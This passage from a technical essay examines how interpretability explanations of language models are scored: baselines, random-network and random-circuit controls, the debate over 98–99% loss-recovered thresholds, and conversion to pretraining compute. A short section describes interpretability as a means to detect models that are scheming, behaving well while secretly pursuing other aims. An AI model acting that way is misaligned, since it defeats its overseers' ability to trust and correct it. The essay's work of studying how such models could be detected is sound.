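The spliced losses are equal, but the more confident model has a lower original loss, so its explanation is further from its target. The constant baseline lowers that explanation's score accordingly, but the shuffled baseline raises it by 22 points. Redwood Research warns that its percentage has little meaning as a fraction and is mainly useful for comparing losses.

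Causal scrubbing does not require this baseline. In a second experiment, the researchers studied induction heads, which help a model continue a sequence it has seen before. They set 0% at the loss of a two-layer model after replacing only the outputs of its two induction heads with their outputs on other text. This replacement raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213. Their initial hypothesis recovered 35% of the difference, which implies a spliced loss of about 0.194. With an invented baseline loss of 1 nat, the same hypothesis would score 96%.

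### The parenthesis checker

The shuffled baseline caused the most problems in a study of a three-layer transformer that decides whether a string of up to 40 parentheses is balanced. On the test strings, 26% of which were balanced, the model had a loss of 0.0003 and an accuracy of 99.99%.

The researchers hypothesised that the model scans each string from right to left. A balanced string has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, and at no point in the scan do the opening ones outnumber the closing ones. The researchers proposed that two attention heads compare the totals and a third does the running check. They tested increasingly detailed versions of this account by replacing activations with those from other strings wherever the hypothesis allowed it.

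Shuffling the labels gave a loss of 4.30 and an accuracy of 61%. The accuracy is about as expected, because two independent draws from labels split 26 to 74 agree 0.26² + 0.74² of the time, or 62%. The remaining 38% of the shuffled answers produce nearly all of the loss, about 11 nats each, because the model typically gave them a probability of around 1 in 70,000.

A constant predictor that always gives "balanced" a probability of 26% has a loss of

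−(0.26 ln 0.26 + 0.74 ln 0.74) = 0.573

and the table scores several versions of the hypothesis against both baselines.

| Version | Loss | Score, shuffled baseline | Score, constant baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three heads, with an improved test of the totals | 0.30 | 93% | 48% |
| Three heads, original version | 0.52 | 88% | 9% |
| Constant guess of 26% | 0.573 | 87% | 0% |
| Running check split up by position | 0.68 | 84% | −19% |
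| Full combined hypothesis | 1.22 | 72% | −113% |
| Shuffled labels | 4.30 | 0% | −651% |

The published table gives the combined hypothesis a score of 72%, which matches the formula, (4.30 − 1.22) / (4.30 − 0.0003). One of the researchers later compared this result with the constant guess in a comment that gives the score once as 80% and once as 72%. The 80% appears to be a slip. The comment's main point, that the combined hypothesis produced a model far worse than one that ignores the input, still holds, since the standard error on the loss of 1.22 was only 0.07. The constant guess would have scored 87%.

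Even the original version, which scored 88%, barely beat the constant guess. Its loss was 1.31 nats on balanced strings and 0.25 on unbalanced ones, compared with 1.35 and 0.30 for the constant. Adding the condition that the string must start with an opening parenthesis reduced its losses to 0.65 and 0.18. This raised the score by 5 points on the shuffled scale and by 39 points when measured against the constant. The 39-point gain better reflects how much the researchers had learned.

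Both scales rank the hypotheses in the same order, so the researchers could still use the shuffled scores to choose between them. The combined hypothesis scored lowest, but that doesn't mean it was the least informative. It makes the most detailed claims about how the heads get their information, and more detailed claims allow more replacements, each of which can worsen the model's predictions. The percentage is misleading when treated as a share of the model's behaviour. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research later wrote that he had been wrong to think he knew what "loss explained" meant.

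### Whether recalibration would rescue the explanation

The researcher who pointed out the problem still considered the result meaningful. Activations copied from other strings keep the original model's variation and confidence, so when the scrubbed model is wrong it is very wrong. At an accuracy of 82%, a loss of 1.22 means an average of up to 6.8 nats on each error, equivalent to giving the right answer a probability of about 0.1%. The researcher expected that a simple rescaling of the outputs would do much better than the constant guess. The rescaled output would be

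new logit = a × (old log probability) + b

with a and b chosen to minimise the loss on the dataset.

On the data used for the fit, the rescaled model's loss can't exceed 0.573 nats, because the fit can set a = 0, which makes the model a constant predictor. The published accuracy allows a rough test of whether it does better. If we keep only the scrubbed model's yes-or-no answers and replace each with the actual frequency of balanced strings among the inputs that received that answer, the loss depends on how the 18% of errors divide between balanced and unbalanced strings. Across all possible divisions, it ranges from 0.30 to 0.47 nats, which is below 0.573.

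The reply is therefore plausible, and the scrubbed model does carry information about the answer. But its score against the constant baseline would be between 18% and 48%. The researchers reported that earlier versions of the running check leaned heavily towards answering "unbalanced". If the combined hypothesis did the same, its score would be close to 20%. The rescaling might give a higher score, because it also uses the model's confidence, or a lower one, because a straight-line adjustment is less flexible than setting the two probabilities separately.

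Recalibration also changes what the score measures. The two fitted numbers come from the correct labels, so they supply the base rate and the right level of confidence, which the hypothesis had failed to reproduce. A researcher who recalibrates the scrubbed model should also recalibrate the shuffled model. The shuffled model's outputs are unrelated to the shuffled answers, so the best rescaling sets a to zero. This turns the model into the constant predictor and lowers its loss from 4.30 to 0.573.

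## Random networks, random errors and random components as controls

A baseline sets the 0% point of a score, but it does not show whether a method would score just as well where there is nothing to find. Researchers check this with a control, applying the same method and scoring to something that, by construction, lacks what the method should detect. If the control scores about as high as the real target, the high score is no evidence that the method found anything.

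Random controls can score well above zero. *Query Circuits* (2025) measured how faithfully small sets of connections reproduce a language model's answers to multiple-choice exam questions. Random sets scored between 0.1 and 0.2, so a proposed circuit that scored 0.2 would have done no better than chance, even though 0.2 could be misread as meaning that it captures a fifth of the behaviour.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), whose title refers to a brain-scanning study that found apparent activity in a dead fish, treats the comparison as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is that the explanation comes from random computation. Researchers apply the method to the real network and to B randomised ones, and compare the scores. The usual p-value is

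p = (1 + number of random scores at least as high as the real one) / (1 + B)

With 100 randomised networks, the lowest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 1%, and with ten it is about 9%. A low p-value means that random computation alone is unlikely to reach the score, but the explanation may still be wrong.

### Untrained networks

An untrained network has learned nothing, so an autoencoder trained on its activations can't find learned concepts there. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tried this on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained autoencoders with 32 active entries on the residual streams of

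- the ordinary trained model;
- the same model with random weights, drawn so that each matrix kept its mean and variance, once with the embeddings randomised too and once without;
- the saved copy of the model from before training;
- the trained model with fresh random noise in place of a token's vector every time the token occurs.

They then scored the dictionary entries for interpretability. A language model reads the text that activates an entry most and describes the entry. Given only that description, a language model then judges whether the right tokens are highlighted in other examples. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgement scores 1.

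In the largest model, the results for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the noise version stayed near 0.5. The randomised versions scored relatively low in the smallest models, and Bricken and colleagues had found a clear separation in one-layer transformers, so the overlap seems to grow with model size.

The noise version suggests a cause. In all the other versions a token has the same vector each time it appears, even if that vector is random. Write an activation as x = Dz, where z lists a few active items and D holds their directions. A random weight matrix W turns it into

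Wx = (WD)z

which contains the same few items in new directions. An autoencoder can therefore recover the identity of the token from an untrained network, and an entry that responds only to "papers", as one did in the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model, is easy to describe correctly. Heap and colleagues also found signs in toy experiments that random layers make activations sparser, and they leave open which effect matters more.

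One measure, the entropy of an entry's activation across tokens, did separate trained from random networks. If p(t) is the share of the entry's total activation that falls on token t, the entropy is −Σ p(t) ln p(t). It is 0 for an entry that responds to one token and about 2.3 for one that responds equally to ten. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained model and stayed low in the randomised ones. Some entries in the trained model had both high entropy and a high interpretability score, which suggests that they respond to a concept rather than a particular word.

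Loss recovered is not useful for comparing autoencoders on trained and randomised models. Heap and colleagues point out that a randomised model predicts very badly whether it runs on its own activations or on the reconstructions, so the autoencoder has no performance to preserve. They conclude that a high average interpretability score does not show that an autoencoder has found learned computation, but they do not claim that autoencoders find nothing more in trained models than in random ones.

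The 2025 release of *SAEBench* repeated the comparison on Pythia-1B and found a clearer difference, with autoencoders on the trained model scoring significantly higher on most measures. The exception was a test in which researchers delete the entries most relevant to one class of text and check that only the classifier for that class loses accuracy. Karvonen and colleagues warn that classifiers on the untrained model start from a much lower accuracy. On a two-way choice, a 20-point drop from 70% to 50% means the classifier has lost all its information, but the same drop from 95% to 75% does not. Karvonen and colleagues designed most of the measures to compare autoencoders on the same model. The tests that the trained model won need the same caution, because its activations may hold more information for any method to read.

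Other methods have given mixed results on untrained networks. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looks for features in a model's activation dimensions, without training a dictionary. Its detection score, where 0.5 is chance, was 0.80 for the trained Qwen 3.5-4B and 0.61 for a randomly initialised copy. The gaps were similar for Gemma 3-4B (0.76 against 0.60) and Mistral 7B (0.84 against 0.68). The paper attributes the random copies' above-chance scores to similarities between input embeddings that survive random layers.

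*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) tests whether a network implements a proposed algorithm by fitting a map between the algorithm's steps and the network's activations, swapping activations between inputs, and measuring how often the output changes as the algorithm predicts. With non-linear maps, randomly initialised networks often scored above 0.8 on a logic task. A flexible enough map can supply the algorithm itself, in which case the score depends more on the map than on the network.

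### Random dictionaries

Researchers can also keep the trained network and randomise part of the autoencoder. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues fixed one part at random values and trained the rest. The table gives their results for one autoencoder design with an average of 160 active entries, at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Probing measures how well the single best entry identifies a concept, such as the sentiment of a review. Editing measures whether changing entries can alter one fact about a city, say its country, without altering others, such as its language.

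| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Dictionary directions kept near a random start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Dictionary directions random and fixed | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Encoder directions random and fixed | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the controls match trained autoencoders, scoring 0.69 against 0.72 on probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing. The two control scores come from different controls, and no single control matches on both. Across all their models and layers, the trained version was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing, 20 of 30 on editing and all 30 on explained variance. Each comparison used only three training runs per autoencoder, so a non-significant difference is weak evidence that the two perform equally.

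Guessing scores 0.5 on probing. An edit that does nothing should also score about 0.5 on editing, because that score averages whether the target fact changed and whether the others stayed the same. The autoencoder with fixed random directions gets 87% of the trained one's margin above 0.5 on probing, but only 25% on editing. Learning the directions therefore makes little difference to the probing score, perhaps because some of the 73,728 entries will correlate with any concept by chance. It matters much more for editing, at least at this layer. At layer 19 the fully trained autoencoder scored only 0.51 on editing, too close to 0.5 for a useful comparison.

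The second row is a weaker control than it appears. Its directions must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. Since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, training can still give a direction a similarity of about 0.6 with any target. Two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any starting point having a similarity of at least 0.8 with a given feature is below 10⁻³¹⁵, but an entry can be useful without matching a feature that closely. When they raised the minimum to 0.95, which still allows a similarity of 0.31 with a target, editing fell only to 0.681 and probing to 0.637.

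The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) cites a test that separates random from trained directions more sharply. When researchers used a few dictionary entries to control GPT-2's behaviour on the indirect object task, fixed random directions did markedly worse than trained ones.

*SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) used a trained autoencoder to detect changes that fine-tuning makes to a model's activations. As a control, it replaced the trained encoder with 32,768 random directions, again with about 50 active at a time, and could still detect the changes. The finding about fine-tuning therefore stands, but it is not evidence about the autoencoder's features. The paper notes that it tried only one random dictionary.

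*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) found that entries learned from an untrained model can score highly on interpretability but do not reappear when researchers retrain the autoencoder from another random start. Reproducibility is usually measured by matching each entry in one dictionary to its most similar entry in another and averaging the similarities. Random dictionaries give a reference point for this measure, and they score above 0 because the best of many random matches is always somewhat similar. In a small transformer trained on modular arithmetic, *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* reports an agreement of 0.73 after long training, 2.44 times the random level, which is therefore about 0.30. Reconstruction had levelled off by the 20th pass through the data, but agreement kept rising for more than 1,000 passes.

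All these controls show what happens when there is nothing to find. A positive control tests whether a method finds a known answer. Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. All four autoencoder designs they tested explained 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features, mostly the most common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%.

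### Random errors of the same size

In 2024, Wes Gurnee compared an autoencoder's reconstruction errors with random errors. Let ε be the distance between an activation x and its reconstruction. Gurnee replaced x with either the reconstruction or x + εu, where u is a random direction of length 1. Both substitutes have the same squared error, so they score the same on explained variance. In the residual stream of GPT-2 small, the reconstructions raised the KL divergence 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points did, and raised the loss 2 to 4 times as much. At attention outputs, the KL ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7.

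Gurnee called the errors pathological but did not know the cause. Part of it lies in the control. For a small error δ, the KL divergence is approximately

KL ≈ ½ δᵀFδ

where the matrix F measures how sensitive the model's predictions are to each direction. Suppose an activation has 100 dimensions, and the predictions depend on ten of them with a sensitivity of 1 and on the other 90 not at all. A random error of length ε spreads evenly over all 100, so only a tenth of its squared length counts and the KL is 0.05ε². Now suppose real activations vary in only 40 dimensions, including the ten that matter. An error spread evenly over those 40 gives 0.125ε², which is 2.5 times as much, although it is just as random within them.

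*Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) tested this idea by rerunning the experiment with random directions that follow the covariance of real activations, and with directions built from real activations. It confirmed the gap for Gurnee's uniformly random directions, but the new directions generally gave a KL closer to that of the reconstructions. The gap nearly vanished at layer 6, while other layers varied considerably. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) found that the model responds similarly to moves towards a reconstruction and towards a real activation, and less readily to moves in a random direction.

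The errors still differ from random noise. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* found that a linear function of the original activation can predict about half of the error vector, which it could not do for a randomly chosen direction. It also proposes that autoencoders introduce some errors beyond those caused by missing features. Gurnee's test therefore supports the claim that squared error underestimates the damage from a reconstruction, but it does not show that autoencoders are unusually bad at capturing what the model uses, because much of the gap disappears with a more realistic random error.

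### Random circuits

A circuit's score should exceed that of a random circuit of the same size, because random circuits can also score well. In the Indonesian sentiment study, randomly chosen heads kept most of the model's accuracy on Buginese text.

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) turned the comparison with random circuits into a formal test in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*. For each comparison, they drew 100 random circuits, building each one by following random paths from the network's input to its output until it had enough connections. To pass, a circuit must be more faithful than random ones at least 90% of the time, at a 5% significance level. Under the binomial distribution, this means beating at least 96 of the 100.

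The indirect-object circuit and the Greater-Than circuit both passed even against random circuits with 90% of the model's connections. However, a random circuit that large can still be easy to beat. If a task needs 50 particular connections and a random circuit keeps each with a probability of 0.9, it keeps all of them only 0.5% of the time. Both circuits failed all three of the stricter tests that Shi and colleagues designed, which resemble Wang and colleagues' criteria of faithfulness, completeness and minimality. Removing about 20% of the indirect-object circuit's connections, or 50% of the Greater-Than circuit's, had little effect on faithfulness.

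Comparing the damage from knocking out a circuit with the damage from a random knockout is less reliable. Knocking out each of the four circuits that researchers had found in trained models did more damage than knocking out random circuits drawn from the rest of the network. This held for only three of them when the random circuits could include the proposed circuit's own connections. For the indirect-object and Greater-Than circuits, knocking out the circuit did more damage than knocking out the entire model when the replacement activations came from an altered prompt, but not when they were zeros. Shi and colleagues conclude that knockout damage alone can't establish a circuit's quality.

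Random comparisons have since become common. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) calls them recommended practice and averages over ten random sets. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, each of the 75 circuits beat all 100 random sets of connections it was compared with. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) studied how four models track whether something is alive. At the size where its circuits first reached 85% faithfulness, they beat random ones by 86 to 94 percentage points, so the random circuits must have scored around zero.

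A random set of connections can be too easy to beat. If it holds 1% of the network's connections, the chance that it contains all of any given three-connection path is one in a million. Such a set passes on almost no information, so beating it shows little more than beating the fully ablated network. Shi and colleagues' random paths avoid this problem because they always connect the input to the output. Circuits for other tasks are harder to beat because they consist of parts that the network does use, and Li and Subramani's component circuits barely beat them.

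## Smaller language models as reference points

A random circuit shows what score a method can reach when there is nothing to find. A smaller language model sets a harder standard, because it has learned a great deal about text. The case for using one comes from Greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, an online dialogue moderated by Oliver Habryka. Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research argued for a very high bar, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind argued against it. The case has four steps:

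- A small model already removes most of the loss that a large model removes.
- An explanation that recovers most of the large model's loss may therefore cover only what the small model can do.
- The abilities that matter for safety may be ones that only the large model has.
- An explanation's score must therefore be very high before it is evidence about those abilities.

### How much of the loss a small model removes

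Shlegeris's example was GPT-2 small, which he said gets most of the way from a mean-ablated GPT-4 to the intact GPT-4. He gave no losses, but measurements on other models support him. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, ran Pythia models with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, not counting embeddings, on about 10 million tokens of the Pile. For all but the largest model, the loss followed a power law in the number of parameters N:

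loss ∝ N^(−0.083)

A model with a tenth of the parameters therefore has 10^0.083 = 1.21 times the loss. The table applies this trend to the running example, where the large model has a loss of 2 nats, and scores the smaller models as if they were explanations of the large one.

| Model | Loss | Score against ablated network (13) | Score against unigram (8.0) | Score against bigram (5.7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
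| Full size | 2.00 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| One tenth | 2.42 | 96% | 93% | 89% |
| One hundredth | 2.93 | 92% | 84% | 75% |

These figures are rough because the largest Pythia model departed from the trend. They still show that a score of 90% is weak evidence for an explanation, since an explanation with that score may capture only what a far smaller model has learned.

### The 98% estimate

Greenblatt estimated that if an explanation of GPT-4 captures less than 98% of its performance on web text, relative to unigram or bigram statistics, the spliced model is no better than GPT-3.5. He called this a ballpark figure that he should double-check. Elsewhere in the dialogue, he roughly calculated a threshold of about 99% for large models.

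The 98% estimate is sensitive to its assumptions. In the running example, a score of 98% corresponds to a rise in loss of 0.12 nats on the unigram scale but only 0.07 on the bigram scale. On the Pythia trend, models with about half and two-thirds of the large model's parameters, respectively, would have those losses. If GPT-3.5 were equivalent to a model a tenth of GPT-4's size, the threshold would be closer to 90%. Greenblatt gave no losses for either model, so readers can't check the 98% from what he wrote. The threshold only has to be high for the argument to hold, though, and 90% would still rule out many published explanations.

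Greenblatt allowed that an explanation scoring 90% might include a good deal that is specific to GPT-4. He objected that we can't tell from the score whether it does.

### Why the remainder might matter

Greenblatt was thinking of using interpretability to check whether a model is scheming (behaving well while secretly pursuing other aims) and to supervise models whose actions people can't follow. Shlegeris added that the most ambitious hopes for the field depend on understanding abilities that the models of 2023 did not yet have. If GPT-3.5 is too weak to pose these problems, an explanation that covers only what GPT-3.5 can do would not serve these purposes.

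This step is the least tested. Nobody in the dialogue offered a measurement showing that dangerous abilities fall in the unexplained part. It is a reason for caution about high scores, even if the remainder turns out to be harmless.

A similar worry applies to single components. Nanda cited a neuron that responds to French text as a sign that models have understandable structure. Greenblatt replied that a model may have many neurons that look like this one, and they can't all be doing the same job. Each probably does something more specific, so the description "detects French" would miss much of the neuron's value to the model. Nanda agreed, and said there are several French neurons, some far more important than others.

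Shlegeris guessed that code which simply continues repeated sequences would recover 10–20% of the loss caused by mean-ablating induction heads, but that "they do induction" might be less than 1% of an explanation of those heads. Greenblatt thought the 10–20% figure fit Redwood Research's causal scrubbing results, but expected "they do induction" to be far more than 1% of an explanation in small models without MLPs.

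### A head that is 77% explained

Nanda's best example of a component explained across all kinds of text was L10H7, an attention head in layer 10 of GPT-2 small. It is one of the two heads that Wang and colleagues had found to lower the logits of names. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) proposed a general account of what it does. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the model predict "love" again because the word has already appeared. L10H7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which raises the probability of "war".

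To measure how much of the head this account covers, they removed everything else the head does. An attention head's output at one position is a sum of vectors, one for each earlier token, weighted by how much attention the head pays to that token. McDougall and colleagues restricted this sum in two ways:

- From each token's vector, they kept only the part that lowers the logit of that same token.
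- They replaced the vectors with their averages for all but the 5% of earlier tokens that the model, at that point in its computation, considered most likely to come next.

They then measured the KL divergence between the original model's predictions and those of the restricted model, averaged over web text. The baseline was the KL divergence after mean-ablating the head's direct effect on the output:

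effect explained = 1 − (KL with the restricted head) / (KL with the ablated head)

| Test | Effect explained |
|---|---|
| Output restricted | 81.1% |
| Attention restricted | 95.2% |
| Both restricted | 76.9% |
| Both restricted, scored by net change in loss | 82% |
| Both restricted, scored by average size of the change in loss | 45% |
| Attention recomputed from the predicted token alone | 25% |
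| The same, after adjustments | 61% |

The 77% is a share of KL divergence, although Nanda described it as a fraction of loss recovered. The two scores based on loss differ widely because L10H7 raises the loss on almost as many tokens as it lowers it on. These increases and decreases cancel in the net change, as opposing effects did when averaged over prompts for the indirect-object circuit, but not in the average size of the changes.

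The last two rows come from a stricter test of when the head attends to a word. McDougall and colleagues recomputed its attention to each earlier token using only the direction in the residual stream that represents a prediction of that token, and left the output alone. The simplest version explained 25%, partly because the head also responds to variants of a word, such as its capitalised form. The version that reached 61% allowed for variants, among other adjustments. In the dialogue, Nanda put the stricter figure at 30–40%, which matches neither number.

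Shlegeris objected that an account that explains 30–40% is not complete, and that the standard should perhaps be "many nines of reliability" rather than anything above 50%. Nanda had said when he introduced the example that, as far as he knew, McDougall and Conmy had found no text on which the head mattered for some other reason. The paper partly supports him. McDougall and colleagues sampled from the 5% of predictions that the head helps most, which account for half of its benefit, and 80% of the sample met their criteria for copy suppression. Nanda recalled that the others were mostly variants of it. The description may therefore be right about what the head is for but poor at predicting how strongly it acts.

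In the control, L10H7 scored highest, but the same restrictions also preserved more than 50% of the effect for many other heads in the last three layers. This is a reason to discount the 77% somewhat.

This score compares keeping one head with removing it, so it does not show how the network would perform if equally good explanations replaced every component. Greenblatt suggested testing this by explaining arbitrary components of GPT-2 medium well enough that the model would still match GPT-2 small if explanations that good replaced all of them.

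### Scoring the difference between two models

Nanda asked whether it would help to report how much of the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-2 an explanation covers. Shlegeris replied that this only rescales the score against unigram statistics, and the algebra bears him out. Let U be the unigram loss, G the small model's loss, L the large model's loss and E the spliced loss. The explanation's two scores, and the small model's own score on the unigram scale, are

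u = (U − E) / (U − L)

g = (G − E) / (G − L)

s = (U − G) / (U − L)

Subtracting each from 1 and dividing gives

1 − g = (1 − u) / (1 − s)

For a given pair of models, s is fixed, so g follows from u and ranks explanations in the same order. The table shows the conversion for small models that score 90% and 98%.

| Score against unigram (u) | Score against small model, s = 90% | Score against small model, s = 98% |
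|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0% | −400% |
| 95% | 50% | −150% |
| 98% | 80% | 0% |
| 99% | 90% | 50% |
| 99.8% | 98% | 90% |

Nanda's proposal therefore leaves the standard as hard to meet as before, but it makes the result easier to read, because a negative score means that the spliced model is worse than the small one. It does not settle how high a positive score needs to be.

### Tasks that the small model fails

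The rescaled score changes much more when the test itself changes. Greenblatt gave the example of APPS, a set of programming problems, on which he supposed that GPT-4 solves 50% at interview level and GPT-3.5 solves 20%. He would be impressed by an explanation that reached 40%. Measured from zero, that is 80% of GPT-4's accuracy. GPT-3.5 gets 40% on the same scale, so the formula gives

g = 1 − 0.20 / 0.60 = 67%

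Greenblatt put GPT-3.5 at about 98% on web text, so an explanation that scored 80% there would have g = 1 − 0.20/0.02, or −900%. An 80% score is therefore close to worthless on web text, although it is strong evidence on the other test. In a comment on the dialogue, Arthur Conmy argued more generally that performance on all text doesn't matter if researchers judge sparse autoencoders on narrow tasks. Greenblatt agreed that a strong result on such a task would show that the explanation contains something GPT-3.5 lacks.

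He doubted that anyone could preserve 80% of a model's accuracy on a hard task. Most published scores measure loss on web text, and he expected preserving 80% of the accuracy to be much harder than preserving 80% of the loss, since solving a problem involves many parts of the model at once. Nanda had a similar concern about exam questions, where the answers depend on factual knowledge that is probably spread over many MLP layers.

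Shlegeris proposed a project along these lines to Nanda. Researchers would derive an explanation from a large model, add it to a small one, and see whether the small model gets 80% of the way to the large model's performance on a task where the gap is wide. Nanda suggested finding a circuit in the large model that preserves 80% of its advantage over the small one when everything outside the circuit is resampled. He pointed out that a big enough circuit will always pass, so the test is only informative if the circuit is small. Shlegeris objected that even a small circuit is only a list of parts, and that researchers must also show that the parts do what the explanation claims. Nanda accepted this.

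This reply is the strongest of the four, provided that the small model fails the task. The indirect-object task would not qualify, because GPT-2 small already gets it right almost every time. Success would also be evidence about only one task, and would not rule out dangerous behaviour elsewhere in the model.

### Gains on a few tokens

In reply to the 98% estimate, Nanda said that GPT-4 is probably not 1% better everywhere. He thought most of the difference that matters for safety comes from a few places where GPT-4 is right and GPT-3.5 is wrong. He speculated that these places might also account for most of the overall difference, citing the Pythia study from memory.

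The study supports him only in part. Michaud and colleagues found that larger models bring a growing share of tokens close to zero loss. But those tokens contribute little to the average loss, which comes mostly from tokens with losses of about 3.5 to 7 nats. The loss on some tokens drops suddenly at one model size, as Nanda's account would predict, but on most it falls gradually over several sizes.

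Even if he is right, this is a problem for both sides. If a large model gains 5 nats on 1% of tokens, its average loss falls by only 0.05 nats, so an explanation that misses the whole gain would still score 98.6% against the bigram baseline in the running example. In the next table, the large model's ability shows up on rare tokens, and each loss column gives the contribution to the average loss.

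| | Common tokens | Rare tokens | Total loss | Score against bigram | Score against small model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large model | 1.8 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 100% | 100% |
| Small model | 2.4 | 0.6 | 3.0 | 73% | 0% |
| Explanation A | 1.8 | 0.6 | 2.4 | 89% | 60% |
| Explanation B | 2.8 | 0.2 | 3.0 | 73% | 0% |

Explanation A does no better than the small model on the rare tokens but gets the higher score. Explanation B fully reproduces the large model's ability but scores 0% because it predicts ordinary text poorly. Conmy argued in the comments that a large model with a lossy autoencoder spliced in could therefore still have abilities that a smaller model with the same loss lacks. Greenblatt understood the intuition but doubted that it would change much. Conmy's argument is a good objection to requiring a score of 98%, but it doesn't support an explanation with a low score, because the loss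 alone doesn't show whether an explanation is like A or B.

### Loss caused by the ablation

Nanda also questioned whether all the lost performance reflects a gap in the explanation. Besides the effects of unusual replacement values, he pointed out that mean ablation changes the scale used in the network's normalisation steps, and that one head may rely on another to cancel part of its output. Shlegeris saw no reason to blame the ablation when the explanation might be wrong.

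Li and Janson's later measurements support Nanda's general point, since most of the loss from mean ablation was avoidable for a typical component of GPT-2 small. A low score may therefore understate how good an explanation is. But Nanda also said it would be very bad if an unexplained 50% contained a different algorithm, and we can't tell that case from a poor choice of ablation by the score alone.

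Greenblatt was open in principle to retraining the rest of the model around the explanation, or fitting a linear function on top of it, but expected difficulties. One is that the retrained parts could learn what the explanation left out, much as recalibration supplied the base rate in the parenthesis study. The explanation's score would then include what those parts learned.

### How much has to be explained

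By the end of the dialogue, Nanda found the argument for 99% interesting but had not accepted the figure. He expected models to be large collections of simple rules that interact in messy ways, which would make 99% unattainable. He said he would be notably less optimistic about the field if it needed 99%. But he thought that listing every feature in a model to show that none is deceptive would need something like 99.9%.

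In the comments, John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thought 99% a reasonable working standard and attributed the shortfall to primitive methods. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind replied that current methods reach 99% only by including a large part of the model, so the explanation is no longer simple. He suspected that the models themselves are messy at that level of detail, and was not convinced that practical uses require 99%.

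Nanda has since moved further from the goal that made the threshold so important. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him in July 2025, reports that he no longer hopes to reverse-engineer models fully and regards mechanistic interpretability as one useful tool among many. On that view, an explanation can be valuable if it helps with a practical task, such as predicting which harmless requests a model will refuse. In 2023, Greenblatt had said he would not count an explanation that covers 20–60% of a behaviour as much evidence in itself, and he wanted researchers to compare any practical benefit with what simpler methods achieve.

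## Converting a loss into pretraining compute

Greenblatt and Shlegeris compared large models with particular smaller ones. Gao had suggested a more general comparison in his 2024 exchange with Nanda and Conmy over the zero baseline. Researchers plot the loss of ordinary language models against their pretraining compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in the initial training on general text. They then find the amount of compute at which the curve reaches the spliced loss. If the network took 100 units of compute to train and an ordinary model reaches the spliced loss after 10 units, the compute-equivalent share is 10%. Bushnaq and colleagues report this quantity as "pretraining compute recovered".

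### The formula

The loss of language models falls smoothly as compute C grows, and researchers often describe the fall with a power law:

L(C) = L∞ + aC^(−b)

L∞ is the irreducible loss, which no amount of compute removes, because the next token is never fully predictable. The constant a sets the scale, and b sets how quickly the rest of the loss, the reducible part, shrinks. Suppose the original network used compute C₁ and an ordinary model needs C₂ to reach the spliced loss. Then

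L_original − L∞ = aC₁^(−b)

L_spliced − L∞ = aC₂^(−b)

Dividing the first line by the second removes a, and raising both sides to the power 1/b gives the share:

C₂ / C₁ = ((L_original − L∞) / (L_spliced − L∞))^(1/b)

The conversion therefore needs two losses and two constants of the curve, but no ablated network. The table shows the results for several pairs of losses, with illustrative constants.

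| Original loss | Spliced loss | L∞ | b | Compute-equivalent share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 0.3 | 38% |
| 4.0 | 4.1 | 1.7 | 0.3 | 87% |
| 2.0 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 54% |
| 2.0 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 0.15 | 15% |
| 2.0 | 3.0 | 1.7 | 0.3 | 0.8% |

The loss rises by 0.1 nats in both of the first two rows. The model with a loss of 2.0 has only 0.3 nats of reducible loss, so the rise increases it by a third. The model with a loss of 4.0 has 2.3 nats, so the rise increases it by 4%. The same rise in loss is therefore equivalent to losing far more pretraining compute in a strong model than in a weak one. Neither the raw rise nor loss recovered reflects this difference.

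The last row is the running example from the first section, in which an explanation raises the loss from 2 nats to 3. The explanation scores 91% against an ablated network with a loss of 13, but on this curve, a model trained with less than 1% of the original's compute would reach the same loss as the spliced model.

### How far to trust a reported share

The third and fourth rows change only the curve. Lowering L∞ from 1.7 to 1.5 raises the share from 38% to 54%, and halving b lowers it from 38% to 15%. Halving b always squares the share, so it reduces small shares by a larger factor. An explanation with a share of 10% at b = 0.3 would have a share of 1% at b = 0.15. Lowering L∞ to 1.5 instead, with b still at 0.3, would raise its share from 10% to 21%.

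These comparisons exaggerate the uncertainty for a researcher who has measured the curve, because L∞ and b must then fit the same data. Suppose the full model has a loss of 2.0 and a model with a hundredth of its compute has a loss of 2.89. Several pairs of constants fit both models equally well:

| L∞ | b | Share at a spliced loss of 2.1 | Share at a spliced loss of 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | 0.30 | 38% | 0.11% |
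| 1.5 | 0.22 | 44% | 0.07% |
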